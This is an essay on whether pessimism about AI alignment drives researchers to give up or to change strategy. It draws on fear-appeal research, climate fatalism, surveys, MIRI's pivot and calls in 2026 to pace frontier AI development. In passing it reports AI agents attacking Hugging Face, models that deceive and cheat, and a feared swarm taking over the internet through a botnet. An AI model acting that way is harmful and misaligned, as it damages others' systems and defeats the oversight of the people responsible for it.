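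Two reviews of experiments tested parts of this model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and pooled effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the few experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people then did. The effect *d* is in standard deviations, and the last column converts it into the chance that a random person who got the message scores higher than one who did not, so 50% means no effect.

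| Review | Message | *d* | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any fear appeal | 0.29 | 58% |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeal that says the remedy works | 0.43 | 62% |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeal that does not | 0.21 | 56% |
| Peters and colleagues | More threat, when people believe in the remedy | 0.31 | 59% |
| Peters and colleagues | More belief in the remedy, when the threat is high | 0.71 | 69% |

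Both reviews found that frightening people works better when they believe in the remedy. The reviews give less support to the other half of Witte's model. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small positive effect even without a remedy, and no conditions in which frightening people backfired. Peters and colleagues found no reliable effect of threat when people doubted the remedy. Hopeless warnings may therefore achieve little, but these experiments don't show that such warnings paralyse people.

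### What climate fatalism can tell us

Climate change is a closer comparison to fast AI takeoff than smoking is, because no one person can prevent it. Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, had some participants read that their own energy use made no meaningful difference. Those participants felt less moral duty to save energy, and in one experiment they reported using more energy a week later.

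*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest message increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. But when participants could get real trees planted by working through a tedious task, none of the messages made them do more of it, and several made them do less. If people respond to AI forecasts the same way, a frightening forecast will spread widely without getting many people to work on the problem.

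Expert researchers differ from these participants in having salaries, colleagues and years of training, which keep people in a field even after they become less hopeful. They can also choose among many remedies, whereas a health experiment usually offers one. Someone who stops believing in technical research can start working on treaties, but an experiment that measured only technical research would count this switch as giving up.

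In 2024 the Guardian surveyed senior report authors from the UN's climate panel, and 380 of 843 replied. Of those, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming, and only 6% thought the world would meet its 1.5°C target. Many described despair, yet they had long careers in the subject. But climate damage increases with warming, so a scientist who has given up on 1.5°C can still work to hold warming at 2.5°C instead of 3°C. A researcher who expects a complete AI takeover has no obvious second-best target, so AI researchers may not persist as climate scientists have.

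### Direct evidence about AI

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Most respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, but they were still working in it. The survey could not show how many others had the same doubts and left.

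Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who broadly split into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The second group valued safety research more, though 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts knew the least about the field's basic concepts, which may be because learning the arguments makes people worry or because only worried people bother to learn them. The survey asked about opinions, so it doesn't show whether the experts who valued safety research did any themselves.

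*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 members of the public. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants did not have to decide whether to act, so the experiments test only the first step in Witte's model.

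The AI safety field has grown while its best-known members have become gloomier. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which updates Stephen McAleese's rough counts, gives about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. That rules out a mass exodus, but many people could still have left. If a fifth of the 400 had quit in despair, the field would have needed 780 recruits instead of 700 to reach the same size. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also brought in money and attention, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pessimism.

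The best test would be to follow the same researchers for several years, asking them each year how likely they think success is and how they spend their time. The cases below are anecdotes, and they overrepresent people who changed direction, because those people publish essays about it, while people who lose heart often just take another job.

### MIRI changes its work

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is the clearest case of an organisation that lost faith in its main activity, after two decades of work on the theory of safe AI. Its new chief executive wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

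MIRI's second reason, which people tend to leave out, was that ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. In Witte's terms, MIRI stopped seeing alignment research as an effective remedy just as it began to see a government halt as possible.

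MIRI changed its work accordingly. A member of its communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the institute had set up technical governance and communications teams and was doing "much less" alignment research. In December, MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilise a response, though the institute still supported some alignment research.

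So pessimism redirected the institute's effort, but the timing suggests that it was not enough on its own. Yudkowsky declared alignment nearly hopeless in April 2022, two years before MIRI announced its change of strategy. MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and did not return until April 2024. Under Witte's model, we would expect a quiet period between losing one plan and finding another, though a newsletter can stop for many reasons.

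### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their systems could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity in the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. His warning reached far more people than a technical paper would have.

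Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Both men worked there and were alarmed by the same danger, but Coxon left while Hubinger stayed and kept trying to fix it. Their views of the danger can't explain the difference. They may have disagreed about whether work inside the company helps, which is closer to what should matter under Witte's model.

Others have responded to their doubts by pursuing different research. Geoffrey Irving co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, to work on neglected approaches to alignment. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, he discussed what could go wrong with the AI companies' plans, especially as models surpass human intelligence. He thinks nobody has a strong argument that the plans will work. MIRI responded to similar doubts by moving most of its effort out of research, while Irving took them as a reason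 to spread research across more ideas.

### Asking for brakes

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200. The signers asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

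The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it expected the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Signing required little of the employees, and most presumably went straight back to building AI.

Still, the letter addressed a real obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might each prefer that everyone slow down but would lose ground by slowing alone. An employee at such a company can believe that a slowdown is necessary and that slowing alone is useless, so the signers asked for a way to slow down together. The attack had also shaken OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it the first security breach he had felt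 "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace development.

In September, Amodei went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

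He says he changed his mind mostly because researchers could now make better use of a pause, though he was also more frightened in 2026 than in 2023. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. To him, studying alignment on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

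Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei still published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November, which outlines legislation that includes independent testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. If doubts about the remedy quickly led to avoidance, Amodei might have dropped the subject.

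Amodei has never said that control is out of reach. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This would be the most direct test of what a developer does when it loses hope, but the company would have to recognise that it had changed its mind, and outsiders would struggle to tell when the promise applied. In the same month, Anthropic was selling a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and listed its shares.

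### The calls for a pause in November

Kokotajlo comes closer to believing that control is out of reach. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks alignment is probably solvable but that people won't solve it in time. When he and his colleagues moved their forecasts forward in November, he wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Fear and low expectations together should lead to avoidance, if anything does.

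Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, responded by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Kokotajlo's longer-term proposal, Plan A, would have countries limit growth by trading permits for computing power, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely, so Kokotajlo can keep working without having to believe that researchers will solve it by any particular date.

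Christiano is less pessimistic. He gives people about even odds of avoiding takeover even if developers rush. Patel summarises him as also thinking that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because slowing down later would be much harder.

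Christiano continues to lead the Alignment Research Center. He and Wiblin describe its research as a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods completely fail. Christiano called for a pause in addition to doing technical work, whereas MIRI largely replaced its technical work with campaigning. Wiblin followed Christiano's warning with advice, as a health campaigner might, begging worried listeners to take a full-time job on the problem or, if they couldn't, to speak about it publicly.

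People with quite different forecasts can also recommend similar things. Kokotajlo debated the economist Ege Erdil in late November, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a bigger argument. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Both thought society needed a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

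None of these people stopped working on AI risk, but anyone who had stopped would not be publishing plans in November 2026. Still, these cases show that people can be deeply pessimistic about alignment research and keep working on AI risk for years, provided they see something else worth trying.

### When motives shape beliefs

Behaviour can also shape beliefs about control. In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) gave people who expected to become parents mixed evidence about day care and home care. Those who thought home care was better but planned to use day care read the evidence as favouring day care. An employee who fears advanced AI but intends to keep building it is in a similar position.

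Critics make this charge against Amodei. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to" believe that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to acceptable levels, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices push others to copy them. The strategy does depend on the belief, but that doesn't show which came first. Someone who thought nobody could build AI safely would be unlikely to have founded an AI company, so we would expect founders to hold this belief even without self-deception.

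Hiring may make people's motives look purer than they are. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates name whatever practice will make them seem a good fit, and that other companies then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Pressure to seem a good fit could also affect what employees say about risk, and colleagues may take those statements as independent opinions.

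Safety researchers could also be biased towards hope, because few people want to spend a career on something impossible. Business founders rate their own prospects highly. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found that 81% of nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs gave their business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and a third thought success was certain. The AE Studio survey is evidence against a general bias towards hope among alignment researchers, since most of them doubted that their field was on track. They may still overrate their own projects, just as an entrepreneur can be pessimistic about restaurants in general but sure that their own will do well.

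The opposite charge is that companies profit from raising alarm. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and notes that Amodei's first essay came days after Coxon's resignation and a company report on criminal misuse of Claude. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that such a company should help decide how the industry regulates itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

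This is good evidence of a conflict of interest but weak evidence of insincerity. A coordinated slowdown would do little harm to the leading company, and Amodei himself writes that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Steps that required Anthropic to give something up, such as halting its cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments over the summer, are better evidence of what it believes. For the same reason, Coxon's pledge to give away his equity is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter.

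Nonprofits also gain attention, and perhaps donations, from alarming forecasts. The climate experiment suggests that people share the gloomiest messages most, which could distort public debate even if every forecaster is honest. Testing whether alarm also raises money would require comparing the change in donations after such warnings with the change at similar groups that issued none.

METR is under pressure from both AI companies and the AI safety community. It refuses money from AI companies to protect its independence, but its staff can work inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. Mother Jones reports that METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Many of its other readers and friends belong to the safety community, which was already expecting bad news. The companies' influence would tend to make METR's reports too mild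 and the safety community's would tend to make them too alarming, and there's no reason to think the two cancel out.
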